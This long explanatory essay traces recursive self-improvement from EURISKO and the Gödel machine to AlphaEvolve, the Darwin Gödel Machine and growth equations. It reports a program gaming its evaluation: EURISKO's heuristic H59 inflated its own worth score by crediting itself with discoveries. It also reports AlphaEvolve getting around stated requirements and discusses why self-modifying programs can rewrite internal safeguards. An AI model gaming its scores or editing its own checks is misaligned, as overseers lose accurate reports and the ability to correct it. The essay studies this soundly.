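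It would also need a way to change how it searches. STOKE can find code that its designers never thought of, but a faster copy would make the same kinds of random changes and score them the same way. To search better rather than just faster, a program would have to rewrite the rules that guide its search and keep the versions that worked. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, developed decades before STOKE, could do this, and it stalled as well.

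## Programs built to change their own rules

Lenat built EURISKO to get past the limits of AM, a program he had written in the mid-1970s to look for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. AM followed heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operation has often been useful, try a more general version of it". It could invent new mathematical concepts but not new heuristics, and its discoveries became rarer as its concepts became more complicated. *EURISKO* (1983) describes the obvious remedy, which was to have the program explore heuristics as well. This turned out to be much harder than Lenat expected.

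### Rules that apply to rules

EURISKO stored every heuristic, or rule, as a unit, a record with many labeled slots. Some slots held the conditions under which the rule applied and the actions it took. Others held who or what had created the rule, how long it took to run, and how useful it had been, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Units for ordinary concepts, such as prime numbers or laser guns, had the same format, so a rule that could examine and change a concept could do the same to another rule or to itself.

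At first this produced mostly useless rules. AM had worked by making small changes to code in the programming language Lisp. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in its short definition of a set of sets gave a definition of a list of lists. Such changes often worked because short pieces of Lisp often correspond to sensible mathematics. But the code for a heuristic could run to more than a page, and a small change to it nearly always made the heuristic worse. Lenat gradually divided this code among dozens of specialized slots, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3. After that, a change to one slot usually gave a meaningful rule.

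Lenat traces one rule, H12, through a complete change:

1. H12 had often been successful. Another heuristic recommended generalizing successful operations, so it added "generalize H12" to the program's list of tasks.
2. H12 began with a quick test of whether it might be relevant, which required several conditions to hold at once. EURISKO made a copy that required only one of them, by replacing "and" with "or".
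3. The copy passed the quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than H12, and it saved no time.
4. EURISKO deleted the copy and created several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, and another banned generalizing the quick test at all.
5. Most of these bans were probably too sweeping, so the program obeyed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the ban on replacing "and" with "or", and a modified version of the ban on generalizing the quick test.

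This is a real, if tiny, case of a program getting better at improving itself, because a failed change to one rule altered how the program changed rules afterward. But the failure ruled out only one or two of a great many kinds of bad edit.

### Space fleets and chips

Yudkowsky gave a different example, writing that EURISKO started with the heuristic "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat wrote that the second rule came out of simulated space battles, and he didn't describe it as an edit of the first.

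The battles belonged to a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. More than 100 pages of rules set out the costs and trade-offs. Lenat gave EURISKO a starting fleet of 20 large ships, similar to what most players would bring, and the program improved it in a loop:

1. It changed the fleet, at first at random, and simulated a battle between two designs.
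2. It listed the differences between the winner and the loser, and framed several rules that would each have favored the winner.
3. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If several survived, it designed fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated more battles.
4. It used the surviving rules to guide the next round of changes.

Fleets with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armor kept winning. EURISKO generalized from these results that the right choice in fleet design is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. Its final fleet had 96 of the 100 ships permitted, with agility just above the minimum.

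At the national tournament in July 1981, a typical opponent fielded about 20 big ships, each with one huge weapon. In the first exchange, EURISKO's fleet usually lost about 15 ships and sank 5, which left 81 against 15. Four more exchanges usually finished off the enemy. The fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organizers then changed the game's rules, which eliminated many of EURISKO's best designs, but a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982. The "nearly extreme" rule still worked, and quickly led to a ship with almost no defenses that had a key role in the new fleet. So a rule from one search helped with another, as recursive self-improvement requires.

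Lenat did much of the work, however. The program needed 146 hand-written units to describe the game. It then ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 percent, and thought that neither could have won alone.

Much of what the program found was also specific to the game. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each one 101. The first hit left 100 people aboard, which was still enough to run the ship.

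EURISKO also worked on three-dimensional computer chips. It began by combining materials and electric fields, and soon arrived at well-known components such as the MOSFET transistor. Here too a person made an important improvement to the search. James Gibbons, the Stanford professor who advised on this work, decided that the search was at too low a level and moved it up to the paths along which current flows. Heuristics that favored symmetry then produced a simple device that performs two logical operations at once. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took more than 10,000 hours of computer time.

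### How EURISKO stalled

EURISKO ran for about 500 hours on elementary mathematics and considered a thousand new concepts. Two hundred proved interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. Those 18 improvements to the program's own methods came about every 28 hours on average. If each had made the next come sooner, the result might have been runaway improvement, but Lenat doesn't report a speed-up. He was disappointed that none of the 11 heuristics was both powerful and specific to elementary mathematics.

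Changes to EURISKO's own code went worse. Lisp has a quick test for whether two items are the same object, and a slower one for whether they have the same contents. One heuristic was to replace a slow operation with a faster one that could often do the same job, so EURISKO replaced the slower test with the quick one in parts of its own code. Most of these replacements caused bugs, though a few were improvements. An optimizing compiler couldn't have made such replacements, because they risk changing what the program computes. EURISKO could, but it had no reliable way to tell which were safe. Lenat had also made its control code editable, and attempts to edit it "always resulted in bugs".

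A new heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth score of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat found that it raised its score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. The program's rules could change any safeguard he wrote into the ordinary code, so he moved a small part of the program to where they couldn't modify it.

To test a new rule, EURISKO might have to use it to create and test a dozen concepts, so even a fair test of a rule took roughly ten times as much work as a test of a concept.

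Lenat's 1983 paper is optimistic and describes plans for further work. According to Yudkowsky, though, EURISKO eventually stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements (k was below 1), and Lenat couldn't take it any further.

### Competing explanations

Lenat's first explanation was about representation, the way the program's ideas are encoded. A search like AM's works while useful ideas are short expressions in the program's language. Each round of discovery builds longer ideas out of shorter ones, so the language has to keep improving or the success rate falls. For this reason EURISKO defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat and Brown also stress representation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), and ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. Haase similarly concluded from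 EURISKO, in *Discovery Systems* (1987), that the form of a representation has to match its meaning closely.

Lenat later put more weight on knowledge. In an article about Cyc, the project that followed EURISKO, Lenat (1995) argued that "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows", so a program that knows little learns little. His solution was to have people write roughly a million statements of everyday knowledge by hand, so that the program would have something to learn from.

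Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked "insight", meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. EURISKO's changes to itself were either blind or came from simple rules, so it explored the possibilities slowly. Several commenters on his post objected. One asked what evidence there was that insight helps anyone create intelligence. Another said that neither people nor computers have any such magical ingredient. A third asked why Yudkowsky had dismissed Cyc without saying what was wrong with Lenat's own theory.

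The commenters had a point about the word "insight". Saying that EURISKO lacked insight means that it found good changes too rarely, which doesn't tell anyone how to build a program that finds more. Lenat's account of representation is more useful because it ties the success rate to the length of the code that the program changes, which can be measured. His results improved when he shortened that code. His account of knowledge is closer to Yudkowsky's than their disagreement over Cyc suggests, since both men thought that EURISKO had too little knowledge of what its changes would do. They disagreed about whether people could supply that knowledge one fact at a time.

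Nobody has properly tested any of these explanations. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that there had been no follow-up studies to find out why AM succeeded and failed, and there were none for EURISKO either. Such studies may now be possible, because enthusiasts found the source code for both programs in a public archive after Lenat's death. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that one enthusiast has run EURISKO "with almost no changes", so someone could now try it without Lenat's regular corrections.

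### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, uses mathematical proof where EURISKO used rough scores. It starts with a policy (the software that deals with the outside world), a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial software, its environment and its rewards. They also define its utility, which is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. As Zhang and colleagues set out the design, it works as follows:

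1. The machine runs its current policy and also searches for proofs.
2. It looks for a rewrite of its software, together with a proof that switching to the rewrite at a stated time would give higher expected utility than not switching.
3. A checker verifies the proof. If the proof is valid and the stated time hasn't passed, the machine runs the rewrite. Otherwise it carries on as before.
4. The rewrite can replace almost all of the machine's software, including the proof searcher, so the next search may work differently.

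Step 2 compares switching now with not switching, which leaves the machine free to keep searching. Suppose it has 1,000 orders left to process and any rewrite takes 600 seconds to install. It has found a rewrite that saves 1 second per order, for a net gain of 400 seconds. If it searched a moment longer, it would find another that saves 3 seconds per order, for a net gain of 2,400 seconds. Installing both in turn would gain only 1,800 seconds, so it should wait. As long as its axioms are true, it cannot prove that switching now is better.

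Schmidhuber calls every rewrite globally optimal in the following sense. If the axioms are consistent and can express the utility, then switching to a rewrite that the machine has proved worthwhile is better than waiting for any alternative its searcher might produce later. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the new software is the best possible. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can prove worthwhile, so a Gödel machine that never changed its original policy would still satisfy the theorem.

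That outcome is likely because proofs are hard to find. The searcher tries proof methods roughly in order of length, so its search time, like that of Massalin's superoptimizer, grows exponentially with the length of what it has to find. The search is optimal in that no other method is faster by more than a constant factor, but that factor can be astronomically large.

The axioms are a problem too. Axioms for chess are easy to write, but a machine that wrote software for customers would need axioms about what those customers will want, and nobody knows how to write these. If the axioms are wrong, a valid proof can justify a harmful rewrite.

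Zhang and colleagues point out another obstacle, a logical one. A consistent formal system can't prove that everything it proves is true, so a machine can't fully certify the reasoning of a successor that uses the same axioms. Recent systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their rewrites on benchmarks instead of relying on proofs.

### The proposed introspection threshold

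EURISKO may have stalled because it had descriptions of only about half of its own functions. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed a more general version of this explanation. They started from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that machines tend to build simpler machines, while living things can have descendants more complex than themselves. He argued that machines above some critical level of complexity could do this too. His design for such a machine had a builder, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three. The builder follows the blueprint to make a new machine, and the copier gives that machine a copy of the blueprint.

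The proposed "introspection threshold" is a similar level for self-improvement. A program above it can recover its complete source code, simulate itself for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and write a modified successor. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, shows that such programs can exist. Zhang and colleagues claim informally that errors build up below the threshold, while at or above it every round brings real gains. Their formal conjecture is only that a system needs this structure to keep modifying itself, and they add that having it doesn't guarantee better performance.

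Their proofs don't support the stronger version. They prove that a program with this structure can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. In the proof, the program does this by going through every possible text in order of length and accepting each one. Even a target of 100 bits, or about 12 letters, comes after more than 10³⁰ shorter texts, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion texts per second. The proof doesn't depend on how good any program is, so the target could just as well be a terrible one. They also prove that no procedure can decide in every case whether a new program meets a given standard of performance.

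The compiler is also a counterexample to the stronger version. Programmers could store a complete copy of the source code S inside the compiler and have it compile, test and replace itself. C2 would still be a fixed point, because a complete copy of S doesn't provide a better S.

The weaker claim, that the structure is necessary, assumes that the program gets no copy of its code from outside and must be able to make any chosen edit to any part of itself. Such a program does need an internal description of itself. But an ordinary computer can give a program its own source file, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the result doesn't apply in that case, though they would not call such a program autonomous. An AI that designs a new system from scratch doesn't need the structure either. It has to understand how to build AI systems, and it could do that without a complete description of itself.

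As evidence from current systems, Zhang and colleagues note that language models have only patchy knowledge of themselves, and that models that criticize and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds. This fits the theory, but they also cite a simpler explanation, that the models can't reliably recognize their own mistakes without outside feedback. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to improve a model's self-knowledge while leaving its feedback unchanged, but there is no agreed measure of self-knowledge.

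One useful consequence of the theory for safety is that no rule inside a program is certain to survive if the program can rewrite every part of itself, including the part that judges changes. So something outside the program has to enforce the rules, as Lenat found when he dealt with H59.

A program that can change its own rules won't necessarily improve them. Suppose a program tries 1,000 changes, of which 10 are improvements and the rest do harm, and tests each one with 95 percent accuracy. It will accept nine or ten of the improvements, along with about 50 harmful changes, and the next round will start from the result. A stricter test, such as the Gödel machine's requirement of a proof, would keep out the harmful changes but might also reject all the improvements. For the gains to compound, a program has to find good changes often enough, and identify them accurately and quickly enough,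 that each round makes the next more productive. EURISKO did this only occasionally, and with a lot of help from Lenat.

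## Language-model systems that improve code, including their own

EURISKO could rewrite its own code, but it had little ability to predict what a change would do. A language model can propose much better changes because it has learned from an enormous amount of human code. Its edits can often run and have a sensible rationale. Earlier programs that evolved other programs needed people to write the rules for making changes. In the Google DeepMind paper *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make the changes instead.

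### The common loop

Most of these systems work in much the same way:

1. A person supplies a working program, decides which parts may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores each version.
2. A language model reads the current version, often with some earlier versions and their scores, and proposes a change.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The system stores the good versions and picks one or more of them as the starting point for the next round.

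The evaluator does the job that Lenat did when he reviewed EURISKO's rules every 12 hours, but it can do it thousands of times. Language models make many mistakes, and a good evaluator rejects most of them. Chen and colleagues found that published systems with more reliable evaluators show stronger self-improvement. Evaluators range from formal proof checkers, which are the most reliable, to a model's assessment of its own work, which is the least.

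This loop is recursive only if the better program helps produce a better proposer, which a faster video game, for example, would not do.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve applies the loop to code of up to several hundred lines. The user marks the sections that may change. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs it has tried, and each request to the language model includes some of the successful ones. In the 2025 version, two Gemini models proposed the changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly supplied many ideas, while the slower, more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones.

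Testing can take a lot of computing, so AlphaEvolve can run quick tests first and drop the candidates that fail them, as Massalin's superoptimizer did. Its predecessor, FunSearch, typically used millions of model outputs to evolve a single function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of outputs, so it can use around 100 hours of computing to test one candidate.

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve's design mattered by removing them one at a time. Results got worse when the model had to start from the original program every time, so the gains build on one another. Results also got worse when a single small model made all the proposals. This second finding matters for recursive self-improvement because it means a better Gemini should make AlphaEvolve better too.

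AlphaEvolve also changes a little of its own method. The language model writes extra instructions for itself, and the system evolves them in a separate database. The researchers tested this feature on the task of finding faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), and removing it made the results worse.

In mathematics, AlphaEvolve often evolved a program that searches for an answer, rather than the answer itself. Each new program had a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, and started from the best answer so far. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones at making fine adjustments. Unlike STOKE, AlphaEvolve can replace its search method as the answer improves.

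The researchers tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent, sometimes by very little. For example, mathematicians knew how to make 592 equal spheres touch a central one in 11 dimensions, and AlphaEvolve found a way to fit 593. Each search program is specific to its problem, though, and improving one doesn't make Gemini any better at proposing code.

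### Speeding up the code that trains the model

One of AlphaEvolve's engineering results does feed back. Training a model like Gemini consists largely of multiplying matrices, and small programs called kernels do this arithmetic on Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. A large matrix doesn't fit in a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts it into tiles and works on a few at a time. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on many details of the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it, and they used AlphaEvolve to look for a better one:

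1. They collected the matrix shapes that people were using in practice and set half of them aside.
2. AlphaEvolve proposed new rules and timed the kernel on real chips, using the other half of the shapes.
3. The engineers then tested the best rule on the shapes they had set aside, to make sure it worked on new cases.

The new rule couldn't make the kernel's answers wrong, because it changed only how the kernel divided up its work. The rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The optimization took days, compared with several months of engineering effort according to the paper, or "weeks" according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

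A kernel that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time. If that saved 1 percent of total training time, this kernel had accounted for only about 5 percent of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

AlphaEvolve came even closer to being an optimizing compiler when the researchers gave it code that a compiler had already optimized. Google's XLA compiler translates AI models into instructions for particular chips through several intermediate forms. AlphaEvolve edited these forms directly, although they were designed for debugging, not editing. The code carried out attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to the others. AlphaEvolve made the main kernel 32 percent faster and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs 15 percent faster. It compared every candidate with the original on random inputs,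 and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

So compilers leave room for large gains, as results from STOKE and SuperCoder had already suggested. But AlphaEvolve changed XLA's output, not XLA itself. XLA would compile a different model with the same optimizations as before unless someone turned the discovery into a general rule. This result also wouldn't speed up training, because the code belonged to a model that was already in use. Novikov and colleagues suggest that engineers could add such discoveries to existing compilers, or eventually make AlphaEvolve part of the compiler.

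Two other results affected the hardware that Google's AI runs on. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The formula recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's computing power, which would otherwise sit idle. AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits in a circuit for a future TPU. That simplification was correct, but Google's chip-design software found it independently at a later stage.

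### How much of the gain returns

Gemini proposed a change that made Gemini cheaper to train, so this loop exists, but it is weak and slow. A 1 percent saving lets Google train the next model for about 1 percent longer at the same cost. For k, the gain per cycle, to reach 1, that extra training would have to improve the next AlphaEvolve enough to find another saving as large. Nobody has measured this, but it seems very unlikely. The next Gemini will be better mainly for other reasons, such as new ideas from Google's researchers and more chips. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say each round of feedback takes months.

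The 2025 AlphaEvolve paper also suggests a stronger form of feedback as a possible next step. AlphaEvolve gets better results out of Gemini than Gemini gets by itself, so researchers could train the next Gemini to produce such results directly. AlphaEvolve would then start from a better model and might get even better results. This would make the model better at proposing code, whereas a faster kernel only reduces the computing time it needs.

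People still choose what counts as better. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes an evaluator that the user typically provides, and a good one can be hard to provide. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it toward valid answers. Many requirements became clear only after AlphaEvolve had found a way around the stated ones or produced something useless. People can therefore take much longer to get the score right than the loop takes to run, which may be only days.

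AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers, and Google made the system generally available in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system's algorithms run across critical parts of the company's infrastructure. Other engineers have used it to optimize calculations on encrypted data (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Most such uses don't improve Gemini, however valuable they are to customers.

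### Changing the compiler itself

A compiler that compiles itself can't improve its own source code S, but a language model can improve S. Engineers have used AlphaEvolve to write new rules for LLVM, which the Clang and rustc compilers are built on. One such rule determines when LLVM copies a small function into the places that use it, which can make a program larger or smaller. AlphaEvolve proposes a rule in C++, and the engineers' tools build programs with it and score it by the size of those programs. A better rule would become part of S.

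Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a team of Claude agents working in parallel had built a C compiler. An agent here is a language model that can run commands and edit files to reach a goal. Recompiling a compiler only translates existing source code, but the agents had to write that code, which meant deciding how to represent programs, which optimizations to include and how to find their own mistakes.

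Still, writing a C compiler is an unusually favorable task for a language model. The C standard defines what programs should do, programmers have published C compilers for decades, and anyone can check a new compiler against GCC. So a working compiler is good evidence that agents can complete a large project with a clear specification, but much weaker evidence that they can invent optimizations that compiler engineers have missed.

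The result isn't a self-improvement loop either, because Claude's abilities are in its weights, and another C compiler doesn't change them. If the agents had written a compiler that made Claude's training much faster, Claude would have benefited indirectly, as Gemini did from AlphaEvolve's kernel.

### An agent that edits itself

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent improves its own code. The simple initial agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The agent could edit its harness but not the model's weights.

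Each round went as follows:

1. The system picked an agent from an archive, which at first held only the original. It favored agents with high scores and few working offspring, but any agent short of a perfect score had some chance.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that this agent had failed and described one general improvement.
3. The agent edited a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
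4. The new agent tried 10 coding tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive and tried 50 more, and the most promising agents went on to 200 in total.

The design let an agent enter the archive even if it scored worse than its parent, because a change that hurts at first may make a later improvement possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix real faults in open-source Python software, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench the score rose from 20 to 50 percent. The best agent had sensible improvements that a human engineer would recognize. It could view part of a file, replace a single piece of text, and try again if its first attempt had changed only the tests.

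### What the self-editing added

The original agent was so basic that almost any competent editing would have helped it. To find out whether self-editing mattered, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made every edit. The agents it produced could get better at fixing software, but none of them ever took over the job of editing. The researchers also varied how the system used the archive:

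| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| System always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| System keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Self-editing accounts for the other 11 of the 30 points, or a little over a third. The archive mattered even more. When the system kept only the latest agent, one bad edit made the next good edit harder, and the score barely rose even though the agents were editing themselves. So a program that rewrites itself but can't return to earlier versions may do worse than one with a fixed editor.

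Another measurement gives direct evidence on whether the agents got better at improving agents. In the full system, 51.3 percent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent was the only editor. Over 80 rounds, that is about 41 usable agents instead of 26. Recursive self-improvement needs this kind of gain, and EURISKO's developer never reported a rising success rate like this one.

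Some of the 11-point advantage may come from higher spending. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, while each of the two main control runs cost about $10,000. The better agents also tended to cost more to run, partly because they made several attempts at a task and then chose the best.

The Polyglot results also call for caution. The 38 percent score came from the same 50 tasks that the system had used to compare agents. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7 percent, up from 14.2. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one, so some drop was likely. In addition, OpenAI's o3-mini solved the exercises, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the self-editing. Claude itself scored 33.3 percent on Polyglot when run in the best agent, compared with 32.0 percent in the original agent. Such a small gain in coding seems unlikely to have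 made Claude a much better editor, though editing an agent and solving a short exercise are different skills.

The gains carried over to other tests. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original's score, although it was developed without that benchmark. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, while the original agent scored 19.0 percent with the same model. So the system had found generally useful ways of working, at least for fixing software.

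### Where the Darwin Gödel Machine would stop

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared their best agent with OpenHands, a human-designed agent that also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands was then the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had checked, and it scored 51 percent on the same 200 tasks. So after 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine had roughly caught up with human engineers working with the same model.

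The result is impressive for an automatic process, but it also suggests a limit. A harness helps a model use the abilities it has. Once the model can find the right file, edit it accurately and check its work, further changes to the harness help less. Replacing Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7 added 9.5 points to the best agent's score without any further self-editing, and that improvement came from Anthropic's researchers rather than the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite a model's training code too, but its developers left this for later because training a model is so expensive.

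People also set the rules for choosing parents, the instructions for o1 and the benchmark, and the system did not change them. The system relies on the assumption that agents that score higher on coding tasks will be better at editing themselves. This is reasonable, because self-editing is a coding task, but an agent might become very good at small repairs without learning to design a better agent.

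Later systems change some of what the Darwin Gödel Machine held fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Suppose agent A scores 45 percent but its offspring are all worse, while agent B scores 40 percent and several of its descendants reach 50. The Darwin Gödel Machine would initially favor A, but B is the better ancestor if the aim is continued improvement. Live-SWE-Agent changes its harness, especially its tools, while working on a problem, so it doesn't need a separate period of evolution first.

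Hyperagents, a 2026 system from some of the same researchers, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this produced gains across several fields and made the system "fully open-ended". EURISKO's rules could also change how the program made changes, but a language model is much more likely to make such changes successfully. Other limits remain, though. If the model's weights stay the same, a better procedure can only make better use of them.

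### Working on the training code

To improve the model itself, an agent has to work on model training. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a very simple system for this. The agent may edit one file, which contains the code for training a small language model, and a single number measures how good the trained model is. The agent changes the file, trains the model and checks the number. If the number has improved, it keeps the change and continues from there. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

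Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, autoresearch can change what a model learns, because its agent edits the training file. But the agent doesn't run on the small model it trains, so it is no more capable in the last experiment than in the first. The process would become recursive if a company used the same discoveries to train the agent's successor. They would have to work on a much larger model, though, and some tricks that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Karpathy's design also keeps only changes that help immediately, so it may miss improvements that need two or three steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse on both benchmarks when it followed a similar rule and always built on the best agent so far.

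Anthropic tracks the progress of its Claude models with a related task, in which a model tries to speed up code that trains an AI model. The best speedup was about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026.

The 52-fold speed-up applies to the training code, not to AI research as a whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 10 go to running training code and 90 to everything else. Making that code 3 times as fast shortens the project to about 93 hours, and making it 52 times as fast shortens it to about 90, so a 17-fold increase in the score saves only another 3 hours. The size of the speed-up also depends on how slow the code was to begin with. AlphaEvolve's 23 percent speed-up was on a kernel that experts had already tuned, and a much larger one on less polished code might be easier to achieve.

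The task also measures only how well a given Claude can speed up code, which is one step in a self-improvement loop. The faster code helps the next Claude only if Anthropic can use the same improvements in its real training runs. People and AI systems together produced the newer model that scored 52, and the score doesn't separate their contributions.

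## When an improvement loop speeds up: the growth equations

An improvement loop can speed up, hold steady or fade out, depending on how past improvements affect the rate of further improvement. Researchers have written equations to describe this effect.

### Turning a process on itself

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky starts with a process whose total output, y, depends only on the time, t:

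y = F(t)

F stands for whatever rule connects the two. For someone who earns $100,000 a year, total earnings after t years are 100,000 × t. Yudkowsky then "adds a recursion" by putting the total so far in place of the time, and by making the rule give the rate of growth instead of the total:

dy/dt = F(y)

Here dy/dt means how fast y is growing.

If this earner buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest, his income rises once, to $100,500, and his total earnings still grow in a straight line. If he instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, his savings grow by 4 percent a year, which is $4,000 in the first year and about $13,000 a year after 30 years, because each gain increases the next.

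Yudkowsky also tested a reader's claim that Moore's law was already recursive. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had only 1998 computers, or had computers from 2018, the 18-month doubling time would change by just a month or so. One commenter disagreed, arguing that engineers have to simulate a new chip before making it, and 1998 computers couldn't have handled the simulations.

In another example, which Yudkowsky called unrealistic, the engineers are themselves programs running on the chips they design. Their first 18 months of work doubles the speed of the chips, so they do the next 18 months' worth in 9 months, and so on. The equation becomes dy/dt = e^y, where y is the total time the engineers have experienced, and its solution reaches infinity in a finite time.

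The acceleration stops wherever F is flat. If the engineers went ten years, by their own clocks, without finding an improvement, they would keep thinking at the speed they had already reached. A compiler likewise stops getting faster after the first pass or two of self-compilation. Yudkowsky wrote that this is why "self-optimizing compilers don't go FOOM," his word for an intelligence explosion.

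### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson replied that "recursive" could mean either that growth accelerates or that several factors form a loop in which each helps the next. Under the first meaning, nobody can call a system recursive until they have shown that its growth accelerates. Loops of the second kind are easy to identify, but some of them never accelerate. He also found Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" because it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

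Hanson had made a similar point at the start of his debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He described tools of type A that help people improve type B, which help them improve type C, and so on back to A. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

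Yudkowsky's way of adding recursion also builds in some growth. It replaces an equation in which F(t) is the total, y, with one in which F(y) is the rate at which y grows. This can speed up growth even when returns are poor. If y is the square root of t, it reaches 10 after 100 years. If y instead grows at a rate equal to its own square root, it reaches about 2,500 in the same time from a small start. Yudkowsky told Hanson that recursion would slow down a process with sublinear returns, but it makes this process, whose returns are also sublinear, much faster. So rewriting an equation can't establish that a real process would speed up. That requires showing that past improvements raise the rate of new ones, and by how much.

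### The power law

The most common equation for this has one main adjustable number:

dA/dt = c × A^r

A is some measure of AI capability or efficiency, and c is a constant that sets the overall speed. (Ord writes this constant as k, but it is different from the gain per cycle.) The returns exponent, r, determines how the rate of improvement responds to A. If A doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^r:

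- When r is below 0, each improvement slows down the next.
- When r is 0, A grows by the same amount every year.
- When r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger, but they are a shrinking percentage of A.
- When r is exactly 1, the percentage gain stays the same, so growth is exponential.
- When r is above 1, the percentage gain keeps rising, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date.

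To see the difference, let A start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of 10 percent a year:

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 10,230 years |
| 0.8 | 7.4 years | 8.5 years | 9.8 years | 150 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| 1.2 | 6.5 years | 5.6 years | 4.9 years | 37.5 years |
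| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | just under 10 years |

With r = 2, A is infinite after 10 years, and with r = 1.2 it is infinite after 50.

This equation illustrates Hanson's point. Whenever r is above 0, past improvements help to produce new ones, which is the kind of loop he described. But the percentage growth rate rises only when r is above 1. If every cycle takes the same time and has the same gain above 1, growth is exponential, which corresponds to r = 1.

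Economists call r = 1 a knife-edge, because growth eventually moves away from a steady exponential if r is even slightly different. Yudkowsky made a similar claim in his 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to a later summary, a process good at developing other processes should either "flatline" or explode when turned on itself, and is extremely unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. In the equation, though, the two outcomes can take a long time to separate, and they would be hard to tell apart from the first doubling alone. Growing eightfold takes 26 years with r = 0.8 and 17 years with r = 1.2.

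Growth with r above 1 may have happened before. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to r = 2. More people had more ideas, and the better technology that resulted could support more people.

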